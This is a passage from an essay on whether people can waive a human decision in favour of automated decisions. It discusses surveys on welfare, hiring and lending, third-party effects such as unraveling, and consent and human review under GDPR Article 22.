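Surveys can help show how many people would want to waive a human decision and on what terms. The most relevant ones concern welfare. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) reports three studies with 3,249 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, 987 Americans, a fifth of them welfare claimants, read that a public servant would take eight weeks to decide a claim, while an AI program would be one to six weeks faster but would wrongly reject 5% to 30% more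 claims. Participants marked their preference on a scale from 0, definitely the public servant, to 100, definitely the program. About half answered for themselves and the rest from the other group's point of view. On average, one week saved made up for 2.4 percentage points of extra wrongful rejections.

The second study asked 1,462 people in Britain about Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, with a normal wait of four weeks. For them, one week made up for 5 points. These rates of exchange do not mean that people would accept the program on those terms. When the program was exactly as fast and accurate as the public servant, the British participants still leaned slightly towards the human, with an average of 45.4.

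Claimants were less favourable towards the program than non-claimants, by 5.9 points on the scale in the first study and 5.7 in the second. When asked to answer as a claimant would, non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness by 6.4 points in the American study and by 4.2 in the British one, where accurate guesses earned money. British claimants predicted non-claimants' answers almost perfectly. In a third study, Dong and colleagues had 800 Americans choose between pairs of AI programs, and claimants gave speed about half the weight that non-claimants did.

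Claimants want automated welfare decisions somewhat less than the general public does, and this difference matters for who should make the choice. The people who argue for automating welfare because poor people need their money quickly are mostly not claimants. An agency that automated every claim based on a general opinion poll would overestimate how much its claimants want automation. Letting each claimant choose would avoid that mistake, provided that the caseworker remains a real option.

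### Choices in experiments and in real applications

In an experiment reported in *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024), 212 participants, nearly all students, earned tokens worth a little money in tasks that depended on luck, effort or talent. Each member of a pair then chose whether an uninvolved person or an algorithm would redistribute the pair's tokens. The algorithm imitated the answers of 506 people in an earlier survey. If 76% of them would have left a certain inequality alone, the algorithm left it alone with a probability of 76%. Participants chose the algorithm about 63% of the time. That figure hardly changed when the human decision maker could see which of two paintings each participant preferred and might have favoured those with the same taste, so fear of bias does not seem to explain the preference for the algorithm.

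Afterwards, though, participants were slightly happier with decisions that a human had made, even accounting for how many tokens they received. They most disliked redistributions that followed no consistent idea of fairness. The algorithm made 13% of its decisions this way, compared with 3% for the humans, because it drew its answer separately for each kind of token. Participants knew that the algorithm relied on a survey, but Chugunova and Luhan deliberately did not explain how it worked. Many had therefore agreed to a procedure without knowing about the feature they would like least.

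Real job applicants have shown an even stronger preference for a machine, but they gave up less. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) studied about 70,000 applications to a recruitment company for customer-service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Of those given a choice, 78% chose the AI. Applicants knew that human recruiters would still make every hiring decision, so those who chose the AI waived only the human interview.

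That helps reconcile the result with the answers Wang and colleagues got from 1,919 American job seekers. Each made eight choices between two hypothetical hiring systems, which varied at random in who decided, how often they wrongly rejected qualified people and what safeguards they offered. Having a human decide raised the probability that a job seeker chose a system by 27 percentage points, about as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% did (28.5 points). The option of a human evaluation from the start added 13 points, and human review after a rejection added 16. Job seekers valued review no more when the system made more mistakes, which suggests that they did not want it only as insurance against error. But they may also have doubted that review would work in a system that made so many mistakes.

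The job seekers seem not to have thought through what they were choosing. They liked a system in which the AI screens applicants and a human then decides almost as much as one in which the AI only makes suggestions; the gap was just 3 points. But under screening, no human sees the applicants whom the AI rejects, so they get an automated decision even though the system is described as leaving the decision to a human.

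Some people would not give up a human decision-maker for any realistic benefit. In *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, women said they would need their results 10 days sooner to accept AI in place of one of the usual two human readers, and 39 days sooner to accept it in place of both. The current wait is 14 days, so even immediate results would not be enough for them to accept replacing both readers.

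### Why a preference is not yet consent

Someone who prefers an automated decision in a survey has not waived any right, and her answer may not predict what she would do. Wang and colleagues presented every safeguard as free, although real appeals take time and effort, and participants could not reject both systems. *Preferences for digital health services among patients with chronic kidney disease* estimates that AI features are worth 31 yuan to patients, but cautions that such figures describe relative trade-offs, not what patients would really pay. A survey of this kind therefore can't establish how much a human loan officer is worth to borrowers in euros.

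Surveys also often ask the general public rather than the people facing the decision. In *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, Bansak and Paulson (2024) asked about 9,000 Americans to compare decision makers for bank loans or pretrial release. When performance was equal, respondents preferred humans on average, though preferences varied widely. But they were judging as members of the public. In the loan scenario, an extra percentage point of defaults lowered the chance that they chose a decision maker by 4.3 points, while an extra point of wrongful refusals lowered it by 2.6 points if the applicants were white and 3.6 if they belonged to a minority. A loan applicant is unlikely to worry more about the bank's losses than about her own refusal.

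Even a perfect survey could not replace individual consent, because whether a borrower's waiver is valid depends on what she knew and what else she could have done. If 63% of people would choose an algorithm, the other 37% have not agreed to one, and the majority cannot release the bank from a duty it owes to them. A legislature can use surveys to judge whether a power to waive would be useful to many people, and the results so far suggest that it would. A bank can use them to learn which facts change people's minds, and therefore what it has to disclose.

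### When the machine is the better choice

The case for allowing waiver is strongest when the automated decision would be better for the person than the available human's. Suppose the software wrongly refuses 4% of creditworthy applicants and the bank's officers wrongly refuse 7%. If a wrongful refusal costs the borrower 1,000 euros, as before, a law that required an officer to decide would cost her 30 euros on average through the extra errors, on top of the 50 euros in interest and the ten days.

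She might also have reason to fear the officer. In the Philippine experiment, 3.3% of surveyed applicants with an AI interviewer reported gender discrimination, against 6.0% of those with a human one. AI interviews also led to more job offers, 9.7% against 8.7%. Jabarian and Henkel disclose that Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at the company after the study, and the survey measured what applicants felt, not how recruiters treated them. Still, if a woman has faced prejudice at several banks, her preference for software is understandable, and it would be odd to make her deal with a loan officer for the sake of her dignity.

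Human review does not guarantee that the machine's mistakes will be caught either. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), an analysis of submissions on how people should be able to contest algorithmic decisions, found that few addressed whether procedures designed to catch human errors would suit algorithmic ones. In the lending experiment described in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), human intervention improved results only when it was disciplined and based on identifiable signals rather than intuition. A loan officer who works this way can add little when a borrower's bank statements contain all the relevant evidence, but paying for a human review may be wise for someone who has just opened a bakery and whose best evidence is the queue outside.

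An average error rate can mislead an applicant who is deciding whether to agree to an automated decision. Software that wrongly refuses 4% of all creditworthy applicants may wrongly refuse 12% of those who were recently ill or have just moved to the country, and she needs the figure for people like herself. The bank may not have that figure, but it could find out by lending to a small random sample of the applicants the software would refuse and another of those its loan officers would refuse, then counting how many in each group repay.

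## How one person's waiver affects other people

A borrower who chooses software over a human decision-maker can make someone else worse off, even if she knows the software's error rate for people like her and freely prefers it. This gives a legislature a reason to limit waivers that doesn't depend on her dignity or judgment. The reason applies even if the bank owes a human decision only to her, so that no one else's consent is needed to waive it.

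### Bargains the law forbids

Calabresi and Melamed's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972) gives the standard account of why a state would forbid a bargain that both sides want. It distinguishes three ways of protecting an entitlement. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement has to pay a price its holder accepts. Under a liability rule, others can take it if they pay a price the state sets, as when a government takes land for a road. If the entitlement is inalienable, its holder may not sell it. A property rule currently protects the borrower's right, and she has accepted the bank's offer of fifty euros and a faster answer. A law against that bargain would make the right inalienable in this sense, although Feinberg would say that it stops her from waiving the right, not from alienating it.

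One reason to ban the sale or waiver of a right is that it can harm other people. If a landowner sells to a polluter, the neighbours' land loses value. The neighbours could pool their money and pay him not to sell, but when there are many of them, each will hope that the others pay. The state could instead tax the sale by the amount the neighbours lose. Calabresi and Melamed prefer a ban only if the tax would be so high that nobody would pay it, since calculating it would then be wasted effort.

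Some harms to others are hard to measure. A person may be unhappy knowing that other people are selling their kidneys or themselves into slavery. Calabresi and Melamed call such harms "moralisms", and think the state must either ignore them or forbid the sale, because it has no acceptable way to put a price on them. Dignity therefore becomes relevant again indirectly, since people who believe that automated judgment is degrading will be unhappy when others accept it. Their unhappiness seems a poor reason to refuse anyone a one-minute loan. It would be a stronger reason to forbid an automated murder verdict, which a court would deliver in the public's name.

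Calabresi and Melamed's other reasons concern the seller's own good. People may want a rule that protects them from their own temptations, much as Ulysses had himself tied to the mast, or other people may know better than the seller what is good for her. Calabresi and Melamed also warn that a ban always makes some people richer, and that this may be its real purpose. When the law stops manufacturers from disclaiming liability for defective products, for example, buyers who get hurt gain at the expense of buyers who don't, because everyone pays a higher price. Similarly, a ban on automated loan decisions would help loan officers keep their jobs, even if its supporters said it was meant to protect borrowers.

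The legal scholar Susan Rose-Ackerman refined this scheme in a 1985 article, "Inalienability and the Theory of Property Rights". She pointed out that a law can restrict who may hold an entitlement, how they may use it, and whether they may sell it, give it away or both. Radin's rule against paying people for a waiver restricts only sales. Porat and Sugarman (2019), in *Limited Inalienability Rules*, cite Rose-Ackerman's objection that vote selling biases political decisions in favour of the wealthy. A legislature worried about harm to third parties therefore has many options between unrestricted waiver and a ban, and should choose the one that addresses the particular harm.

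### A review desk with fewer users

Suppose a lender's human review desk costs 9,000 euros a year plus 10 euros per case, and the lender divides the total equally among the people who use it. If 1,000 people bring one case each, each pays 19 euros. If one of them waives review, she saves 19 euros but the desk saves only 10, so the other 999 have to cover the remaining 9 euros. That adds less than a cent to each person's share, which none of them would notice. But if 900 people waived review, the remaining 100 would each pay 100 euros.

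The desk may close even when its reviews are worth more than they cost. Suppose 500 users value a review at 15 euros, 400 at 25 and 100 at 80. The reviews are then worth 25,500 euros a year and cost 19,000, a surplus of 6,500. At a price of 19 euros, the first 500 users leave. This raises the price to 28 euros, so the next 400 leave too. The last 100 would then have to pay 100 euros each, more than the 80 at which they value a review, so the lender closes the desk even though every user has chosen sensibly.

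Calabresi and Melamed's tax would prevent this. If everyone who waived review had to pay 9 euros towards the desk, waiving would save a user only the 10 euros that her own case costs. People who value review at less than 10 euros would still waive it, and they should, but nobody in the example values it that little. The desk would stay open with all 1,000 users. However, the 500 who value review at 15 euros would each pay 19 euros for it, and they might reasonably ask why they should support a service for others.

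Reviews also help people who never ask for one, because they reveal faults in the software. Suppose the software makes a particular mistake in one application out of 200. Staff who review 1,000 applications will almost certainly find it, but if waivers reduce the number of reviews to 100, staff have about a 61% chance of missing it. The lender can easily avoid this problem by having staff check a random sample of decisions, whether or not those customers waived review.

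### When asking for a human looks suspicious

Waivers can also make people who don't waive look bad. Peppet (2011) described this problem for personal data in *Unraveling Privacy*. His first example was car insurers that give drivers a discount for letting a device record how they drive. He explained the problem with a standard example from economics, in which a buyer knows that a crate holds at most 100 oranges but cannot open it before paying. The seller may stay silent about the number but may not lie. A seller with 100 oranges will say so, because otherwise the buyer will assume there are fewer. The buyer can then infer that a silent seller has at most 99, so a seller with 99 speaks up too, and so on down to the seller with one orange, who gains nothing by speaking. Economists call this unraveling. Peppet concluded that giving people control over their data does not protect their privacy,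 because people with good news will disclose it and buyers will then assume the worst about everyone else.

The same thing could happen to borrowers who want a human decision. Suppose that borrowers fall into four equal groups, with default risks of 2, 4, 6 and 8%. Loan officers cannot tell the groups apart, so everyone who chooses an officer pays a charge equal to the average risk of those who do. The machine can tell them apart and charges each borrower for her own risk. At first everyone uses an officer and pays 5%. The safest group has the most to gain and leaves first, which raises the average to 6%. The 4% group then leaves, raising it to 7%, and when the 6% group leaves too, anyone who still asks for an officer pays 8%. Asking for a human has become a sign of bad risk. (The 4% group would actually gain by leaving at the same time as the safest group. The average would then jump straight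 from 5 to 7%, but it would end at 8% all the same.)

On a loan of 10,000 euros, the safest borrower pays 300 euros less for her risk than at the start, and the riskiest pays 300 euros more. The gains and losses cancel out, so the borrowers as a whole lose no money. This assumes that none of them cared about having a human decide. If every borrower would pay 150 euros for a human decision, the chain of waivers stops partway.

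| Default risk | Charge when everyone uses an officer | Charge if nobody values a human decision | Charge if everyone values one at 150 euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 500 euros | 200 euros, machine | 200 euros, machine |
| 4% | 500 euros | 400 euros, machine | 400 euros, machine |
| 6% | 500 euros | 600 euros, machine | 700 euros, officer |
| 8% | 500 euros | 800 euros, either | 700 euros, officer |

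While the safest borrowers still use officers, a borrower in the 4% group (last column) could save only 100 euros by switching to the machine, so she stays with an officer. When the safest borrowers leave, the officer's price rises to 600 euros and the saving to 200, so she switches. She now pays 100 euros less than at the start but has lost a human decision worth 150 to her. Although she chose freely, other people's choices left her 50 euros worse off. Counting one borrower from each group, the four have lost 300 euros in total, because they lost two human decisions that they valued at 150 euros each. The bank saves the officers' time on those two decisions, so the change is wasteful only if that time would have cost less than 300 euros.

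### What stops the chain

The example assumes that borrowers know their own risk, that switching costs them nothing, and that lenders may charge people more for choosing an officer. It also assumes that the machine is better than an officer at telling safe borrowers from risky ones. If officers were better at it, the safest borrowers would pay for an officer, and lenders would treat choosing the machine as a sign of risk.

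Peppet lists obstacles that have stopped or slowed unraveling in practice. Disclosure may cost too much. People may not know the facts about themselves, and a borrower who doesn't know how risky she is can't prove that she doesn't know, so a lender can't tell whether she is hiding something. Buyers may also be unable to tell how bad the undisclosed facts are. Before American law required nutrition labels, only makers of low-fat salad dressings put the fat content on the bottle, and shoppers apparently could not tell which of the other dressings were moderately fatty and which were very fatty. Social norms can also help. When American colleges made SAT scores optional, some women and African-American applicants withheld respectable scores, possibly because they thought the test unfair. Peppet did not expect these obstacles to protect people much, because insurers and banks know what to infer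 from a refusal.

The best evidence comes from the kind of insurance he was worried about. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) studied more than a million American drivers whose insurer offered them a discount for a few months of monitoring. Safer drivers were more likely to accept, as the theory predicts, and those who accepted became 30% safer while monitored. But few drivers accepted, and the market did not unravel. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average driver disliked monitoring as much as losing $93, which corresponds to the 150 euros in the example. The insurer also could not charge unmonitored drivers much more, because they could switch to a competitor. Compared with a market without monitoring, drivers and the insurer together gained about $13 a year per driver.

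That is reassuring, but the data end in 2016. Even without unraveling, a company can remove the option to refuse tracking by requiring it. According to Consumers' Checkbook's *Should You Let Your Insurer Invade Your Privacy*, nine of the ten largest American car insurers now offer tracking, and a few smaller companies require it of every customer.

In theory, letting borrowers choose to share their bank records can leave all of them worse off. *Open Banking* (He, Huang and Zhou, 2022) models a bank competing with a financial technology company that borrowers can allow to see their records. Each lender runs its own imperfect test of whether a borrower is creditworthy. The lender with the worse test risks winning borrowers its rival turned down, so it makes fewer offers, which lets the stronger lender charge more. Every borrower can lose if shared records make the newcomer much better at testing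 than the bank. Borrowers who share then face less competition among lenders, and lenders treat not sharing as a sign of bad credit. Borrowers who would never share for privacy reasons do no better than before and may do worse. In the model, however, borrowers no longer all lose if there are several newcomers of similar ability. A regulator who took the model seriously would therefore have reason to encourage more lenders before restricting anyone's consent.

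Other people's disclosures can help or hurt those who keep quiet. In an example from *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data* (2026), an insurer puts the chance that a customer values its cover highly at 3/8, and it charges a high premium whenever that chance is above 1/3. A retailer then identifies some of the customers most likely to value the cover highly. Among the remaining customers, the chance falls to exactly 1/3, so the insurer offers them the lower premium. In the model in *The Source of Data Value* (2026), by contrast, the customers who stay anonymous are mostly those who strongly prefer one seller's product, and their price can rise. Whether a waiver hurts the people who refuse it depends on which people refuse, so a legislature can't assume that it does.

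### Whether the others have a complaint

Ordinary markets have the same effects. A village shop may close because most villagers shop online, and when careful drivers move to a cheaper insurer, premiums go up for the drivers they leave behind. Hardly anyone thinks the careful drivers should have to stay. Such losses normally don't give anyone a right to stop other people's bargains.

A defender of restrictions could fairly reply that nobody has a right to a village shop, whereas the law might give every borrower a right to human review, which some could not afford at 100 euros. But this supports a claim against the lender. If borrowers are entitled to affordable review, the lender should provide it, and it is hard to see why another customer should have to use a service she doesn't want in order to keep the price down.

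The gains to people who waive also count. While everyone used a loan officer, the safest borrowers in the four groups were each paying 300 euros more than their own risk justified. If the machine were banned, they would keep paying it. Peppet recognised that limits on disclosure put consumers' interests in conflict, and he expected many educated and affluent people to be among those who gain from disclosure. A ban might therefore help poorer borrowers on the whole. But it would do so clumsily, because a careful cleaner who is a better risk than a reckless executive would be subsidising his loan.

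### Remedies short of a ban

A subsidy would keep the review desk open at little cost. If the lender has 9,000 customers, it could charge each of them one extra euro a year and charge users only 10 euros a case, which all 1,000 users would be willing to pay. Most of the other 8,000 customers would pay a euro for a desk they don't use that year, but they might need it the next. Forcing all 1,000 users to use the desk at 19 euros would also keep it open, but half of them would be worse off.

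Dealing with suspicion is harder. Peppet divides the possible rules into "don't ask", "don't tell" and "don't use". Under a "don't ask" rule, employers may not ask job applicants about their family plans, but applicants whose answer would please an employer can volunteer it, and the employer will draw conclusions about the rest. "Don't tell" rules work for bank examiners but would be oppressive for individuals, who normally have a right to talk about themselves. Peppet therefore thinks "don't use" rules are the most promising, although they are paternalistic and hard to enact. His main example is the American Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which bars health insurers from using genetic information.

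A rule of this kind could forbid lenders from charging a borrower more because she asked for a human. In the original four-group example, anyone could have an officer at 5%. The two safer groups would still choose the machine, so the lender would lose 200 euros on each borrower who stayed with an officer. It could recover the loss by adding one percentage point to everybody's charge, and the four groups would pay 3, 5, 6 and 6%. The riskiest borrowers would be much better off than when they paid 8%, and the safest would keep most of their gain. But a rival that offered only the machine could charge the safest borrowers 2% and take them all. The rule would work only if every lender had to offer both routes, or if lenders shared the losses. A welfare agency has no competitors, so it could instruct its staff not to treat a request for a caseworker as a sign of fraud.

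If the people affected belong to a union, they could decide together. Suppose an employer wants software to settle disputes about shifts, and the desk's 1,000 users are its employees. Their union can take into account the costs that one member's waiver imposes on others, which no member has much reason to do alone. But if the union asked members to vote on keeping the desk at a flat 19 euros a case, the 500 who value a review at 15 euros would vote against it, and the result would be a tie. With slightly different numbers, a majority would abolish a desk that the minority badly needs. It seems better for the union to negotiate the price and staffing of human review, and for each member to decide whether to use it.

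Letting people cancel their waivers would help other people less than it helps those who waived. Porat and Sugarman propose a middle rule, under which a person may transfer an entitlement but can always take it back. They admit that this seems useless for preventing costs to third parties, since someone who ignored those costs when she made the bargain will probably keep ignoring them. It does give third parties time to persuade her to cancel. But strangers who use the same bank are unlikely to try, and by the time anyone cancels, the bank may have stopped offering human review.

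These remedies work least well in a criminal court. Suppose that 80 of 100 defendants are guilty. Sixteen of the 20 innocent defendants choose an automated verdict because they trust the software, and 24 of the guilty choose one because they hope it will make a mistake. Of the 60 who insist on a human judge, 56 are guilty, which raises the proportion from 80% to 93% and gives the judge more reason to suspect the four who are innocent. American judges must tell juries not to hold a defendant's silence against him, and a court could treat his refusal of the software the same way. But a judge who sees such defendants every week probably could not follow that instruction herself. Forbidding automated verdicts would protect the four, but if the software really is more accurate, it would also deny the other 16 a verdict they had good reason to want.

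## What consent can and cannot give up under the GDPR

The GDPR lets people waive a human decision, but not completely. Under Article 22, a borrower can agree to let software decide on her loan. If she doesn't like the result, she can still ask for a human review, which the bank must provide free of charge. The main effect of her consent is that the software decides first and a loan officer looks at the case only if she asks.

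### A prohibition with three exceptions

Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. PANELFIT's *Right not to be Subject to Automated Decision-Making*, part of a guide for researchers, draws on guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities. Its examples of legal effects include ending a contract, denying a welfare benefit and refusing someone citizenship. A decision is similarly significant if, for instance, it has long-lasting effects, excludes someone or refuses their online loan application.

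Lawyers disagreed for years about whether Article 22 is a prohibition or a right that people have to exercise. According to PANELFIT, the authorities read it as a general prohibition, mainly because of recital 71 in the preamble. Bygrave and others pointed to its wording and its place in the chapter on individual rights as evidence that people have to exercise it. If they did, a bank could run its software on everyone who didn't object, and most borrowers would go without a human decision because they had never heard of Article 22. If it is a prohibition, the bank needs a legal ground before it runs the software, and a borrower's silence is not one.

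On 7 December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice treated the GDPR's rule on automated decisions as a prohibition, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. When the applicant asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted, the bank would be unable to explain the score and the agency would not have to, leaving a gap in the applicant's protection.

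The ruling matters to a borrower who pays 50 euros extra to have a loan officer decide her application. If the officer nearly always follows an outside agency's score, the agency may legally count as the decision-maker, and the borrower would not get the human decision she paid for.

Article 22(2) sets out three exceptions to the prohibition. A decision may be fully automated if it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents.

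| Exception | Does the person have to agree to automation? | Can the person withdraw? | Does Article 22 guarantee human review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary for a contract | No, only to the contract | No | Yes |
| Authorised by law | No | No | No, but the law must include suitable safeguards |
| Explicit consent | Yes | Yes, for later decisions | Yes |

A welfare claimant may therefore have less protection than a borrower. A legislature can automate the decision on his claim without his consent, and he gets human review only if that law or another one provides for it.

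The GDPR mostly does not cover criminal defendants, because a separate directive from 2016 covers data processing by police, prosecutors and criminal courts. Article 11 of that directive also bans solely automated decisions, except where a law authorises them and guarantees human intervention. It has no exception for consent, so under data protection law a defendant cannot make an automated verdict lawful by agreeing to it.

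### What a borrower keeps after consenting

When a bank relies on consent or a contract, Article 22(3) requires it to protect the borrower's interests and, at a minimum, to let her obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. The authorities' guidelines require a reviewer who can change the result and who considers all the relevant data, including anything she adds, such as an explanation for missed payments.

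The bank cannot charge her for this. Article 12(5) makes any action taken under Articles 15 to 22 free of charge, unless the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive, which the bank would have to prove. A borrower can therefore choose the software at 6.0% and, if it rejects her application, have an officer review it for free. She would pay the 50 euros only to have the officer decide first.

There are still reasons to want an officer to decide from the start. Article 12(3) gives the bank a month to respond to a request, and up to two more if the request is complex or the bank has received many, whereas the officer in the example needs ten working days. A borrower who expects the software to refuse her may therefore get an answer sooner by starting with the officer. An officer who has seen the software's refusal may also be less willing to approve the loan than one who hasn't. A borrower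 whom the software approves on poor terms may never think to contest the decision, like the satisfied customer in Bygrave's example who could have had a larger loan.

### Whether the review can also be waived

If the bank's form also says that the borrower gives up human review, that sentence is very probably ineffective. Under Article 22(2), her consent lifts only the prohibition in Article 22(1). The duty to provide review arises because she consented, so it would be odd if the same consent could remove it. The words "at least" in Article 22(3) also suggest a minimum that the bank may exceed but not reduce. Article 23 allows EU and national legislatures to restrict these rights for listed purposes and under conditions, but the GDPR gives no such power to the person who holds them.

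The GDPR contains no sentence declaring the right to review unwaivable, so this argument rests on the regulation's structure. The drafters had a model for such a sentence in Germany's data protection act, which before 2018 provided that no contract could exclude or restrict a person's rights to access, correct and erase data. Although a bank could argue that they left it out deliberately, they had little need for it, because a guarantee that applies only to people who have consented or have a contract would be worth little if every bank could remove it in the small print.

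In the terms of the philosophical debate, the borrower can waive the right to have a human make the first decision, but not the right to review. She doesn't have to use the right to review, and can instead accept a refusal and apply elsewhere. She can probably also settle a dispute once it has arisen. If she contests a refusal and the bank offers her 200 euros to drop the matter, she knows the outcome and can judge the offer. That is much less worrying than a promise she made before the decision. The authority could still investigate the bank, because she cannot release it from its duties to the regulator.

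A bank that understood these rules would pay nothing for an advance waiver of review, because the borrower could take the money and still ask for review. A borrower who is sure she will never need review therefore loses a possible discount, which on the earlier figures would be at most about 5.56 euros. If the software wrongly refuses 4% of creditworthy applicants, each wrongful refusal costs the applicant 1,000 euros, and review corrects half of them, then review is worth 20 euros on average to a creditworthy applicant. The rule is paternalistic towards the few who would sensibly sell their right to review, but it costs them very little.

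### A letter from the hospital

Article 22(4) is stricter about sensitive data, such as data about health, religion, ethnic origin and sexual orientation. An automated decision may not rest on such data unless the person has explicitly consented to its use or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. Both cases require suitable safeguards.

A borrower's letter explaining that she missed two payments because she was in hospital contains health data. If the bank relies on the contract exception, it may run her income and debts through the software without her consent, but it needs her explicit consent before the software can take account of the letter, even though her hospital stay is the fact most likely to help her.

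The Court of Justice has also interpreted the category of sensitive data broadly. In August 2022 it held, in a Lithuanian case about officials' published declarations of interests, that the category includes data from which someone could infer a person's sexual orientation. Bank statements can support similar inferences because they show payments to clinics, churches and trade unions. A lender whose software reads them line by line may therefore need explicit consent from nearly every applicant, whatever other exception it relies on.

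Even then, consent isn't always enough. Article 9(2)(a) lets EU or national law provide that a person's consent cannot lift the ban on using sensitive data, which is an unusually direct permission to make a protection unwaivable. A country that considered genetic data too dangerous for automated lending could forbid its use there even when borrowers consent.

### Freely given, for fifty euros

The GDPR defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes. For automated decisions, consent must also be explicit. Ticking a box beside a clear statement could be enough, but simply continuing with the application would not. The bank must be able to prove that the borrower consented.

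The most important test of whether consent is free is in Article 7(4), which requires "utmost account" to be taken of whether a contract depended on consent to processing that the contract did not need. Recital 43 presumes that such consent is not free. Consider a bank that grants only automated loans and requires every applicant to consent to automation. If automation is necessary for the contract, the bank can rely on the contract exception and does not need the applicants' consent. If it is not necessary, the bank has made the loan conditional on unnecessary processing, and their consent is presumably invalid. Consent is therefore useful only to a bank that also offers a human decision.

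The bank in the example does offer one, for 50 euros more. It is uncertain whether that price makes the consent invalid. The authorities' 2020 guidelines on consent include the example of a bank that asks its customers to let other companies use their payment details for marketing. In the authorities' view, consent is not free if a customer who refuses would lose the account or, depending on the case, pay a higher fee. But in July 2023 the Court of Justice held, in a case about Facebook, that users who refuse unnecessary processing must have an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee".

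The two positions can be reconciled for the loan. Charging customers a higher fee for refusing marketing can only be pressure to consent, because their refusal costs the bank nothing extra. A borrower who refuses automation does take up an officer's time, so a surcharge that covers this cost looks appropriate, though one well above it starts to resemble the marketing fee. A cautious bank would probably charge less than the officer's time costs, or offer both options at the same price.

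Recital 43 also warns against relying on consent where there is a clear imbalance of power, especially with public authorities. A welfare office that asks a claimant to accept an automated decision will therefore struggle to show that he agreed freely, particularly if his rent is due. The office would need a statute instead. This protects the claimant from a pressured choice, but he may get no choice at all, since a statute can require either an automated decision or a human one. A private bank has power over its customers too, but a borrower who can go to a competitor is in a much better position than a claimant who has only one welfare office.

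Consent also has to be specific. Agreeing to an automated decision on one loan doesn't cover marketing or insurance, and it's doubtful that a borrower can consent specifically to ten years of decisions that neither side can describe yet. Even if she could, Article 7(3) lets her withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting. She can't sign away that right, so she keeps the freedom to choose each year, which was worth 250 euros to her in the earlier example.

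Withdrawing consent does not affect the lawfulness of earlier processing, so it does not change a decision the software has already made. For a single one-minute loan, the right to review protects the borrower. The right to withdraw matters more for a standing waiver. If she withdraws, the bank could presumably charge her the officer's rate for later loans, but demanding past discounts back would penalise her for withdrawing. Recital 42 rules that out, because it treats consent as free only if a person can refuse or withdraw it "without detriment".

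### Consent to an algorithm one does not understand

The GDPR requires the bank to give her meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, its significance and its likely consequences for her. An Italian case shows that consent can be invalid when such information is missing. Mevaluate planned an online platform on which an algorithm would calculate people's reputation ratings from documents users uploaded. Italy's data protection authority banned the plan in 2016, and a court in Rome largely lifted the ban. On 25 May 2021 the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for civil cases, set that judgment aside. It held that people have not validly consented to a rating if they cannot know in outline how the algorithm works and which elements it uses.

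The Rome court had given weight to the fact that people would join the platform voluntarily, but the Court of Cassation answered that joining a platform does not amount to accepting an algorithm whose workings are unknowable. Mevaluate's dispute arose under Italy's older data protection rules and did not depend on Article 22, but the GDPR requires informed consent too, so the reasoning carries over easily. It also limits what the borrower can waive. Even if she tells the bank she doesn't care how the software works as long as the loan is cheap, on the Italian court's reasoning the bank still has to make the explanation available, though she doesn't have to read it.

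It is harder to settle how much explanation is enough, and Mevaluate's case came back to the Court of Cassation in 2023. Few people could follow the mathematics of a credit model, so requiring them to would effectively abolish consent to automated lending. The EU's Court of Justice gave a sensible answer in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. A complicated formula is not enough, but telling them how far different data would have changed the result might be.

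That ruling concerned the right to information on request, which people usually exercise after a decision. But a bank that can give such an explanation afterwards can also give most of it beforehand, while the borrower is still choosing between the software and the officer. A bank that cannot explain its model in such terms may be unable to obtain valid consent from anyone.

### Why the contract exception may matter more

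A bank would rather not depend on consent, because it would have to offer a real alternative, explain the software, keep proof that each customer agreed, and let customers withdraw that agreement. Under the contract exception, it still has to explain the software and provide review, but it does not need the customer to agree to automation. A borrower who applies for a loan is asking for a decision, and if automation is necessary for that decision, the bank can use it without a waiver from her.

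Much therefore depends on the word "necessary", which the authorities interpret strictly in their guidelines on automated decisions. Automation is not necessary if the company could achieve the same goal in an effective and less intrusive way. It might be necessary, for example, when an employer receives tens of thousands of applications for one job and uses software to remove the irrelevant ones. In the Facebook case, the Court of Justice was similarly strict about the contract ground for ordinary data processing, requiring that the processing be objectively indispensable and have no workable, less intrusive alternative.

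The bank in the example would fail this test. It offers a loan officer at 6.5%, so it can decide without the software. Offering a choice helps the bank obtain valid consent but weakens any claim that automation is necessary. A bank with a million applicants and three loan officers would have a better case. This creates an unfortunate incentive, because a bank could strengthen its claim by employing fewer loan officers.

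### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed relaxing the test as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Its version of Article 22 would allow companies to fully automate a decision that is necessary for a contract, even if a human could also have made it. The Commission presented this in recital 38 as a clarification to provide legal certainty. Companies would have to choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated systems, but they would no longer have to compare the automated system with a human decision-maker, such as a loan officer.

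Under that rule, the bank could stop offering decisions by a loan officer. Software would decide every application at the 6.0% rate, and anyone it refused could ask for review. A borrower who wanted a person to make the original decision could not insist on it, even by offering to pay more. The tests of free consent would not help her, because the bank would not be asking for consent. The right to an original human decision would then largely disappear from contracts, leaving only the review. In one respect this would be more honest than the present law, since a borrower with no real choice would not have to tick a box saying she had one.

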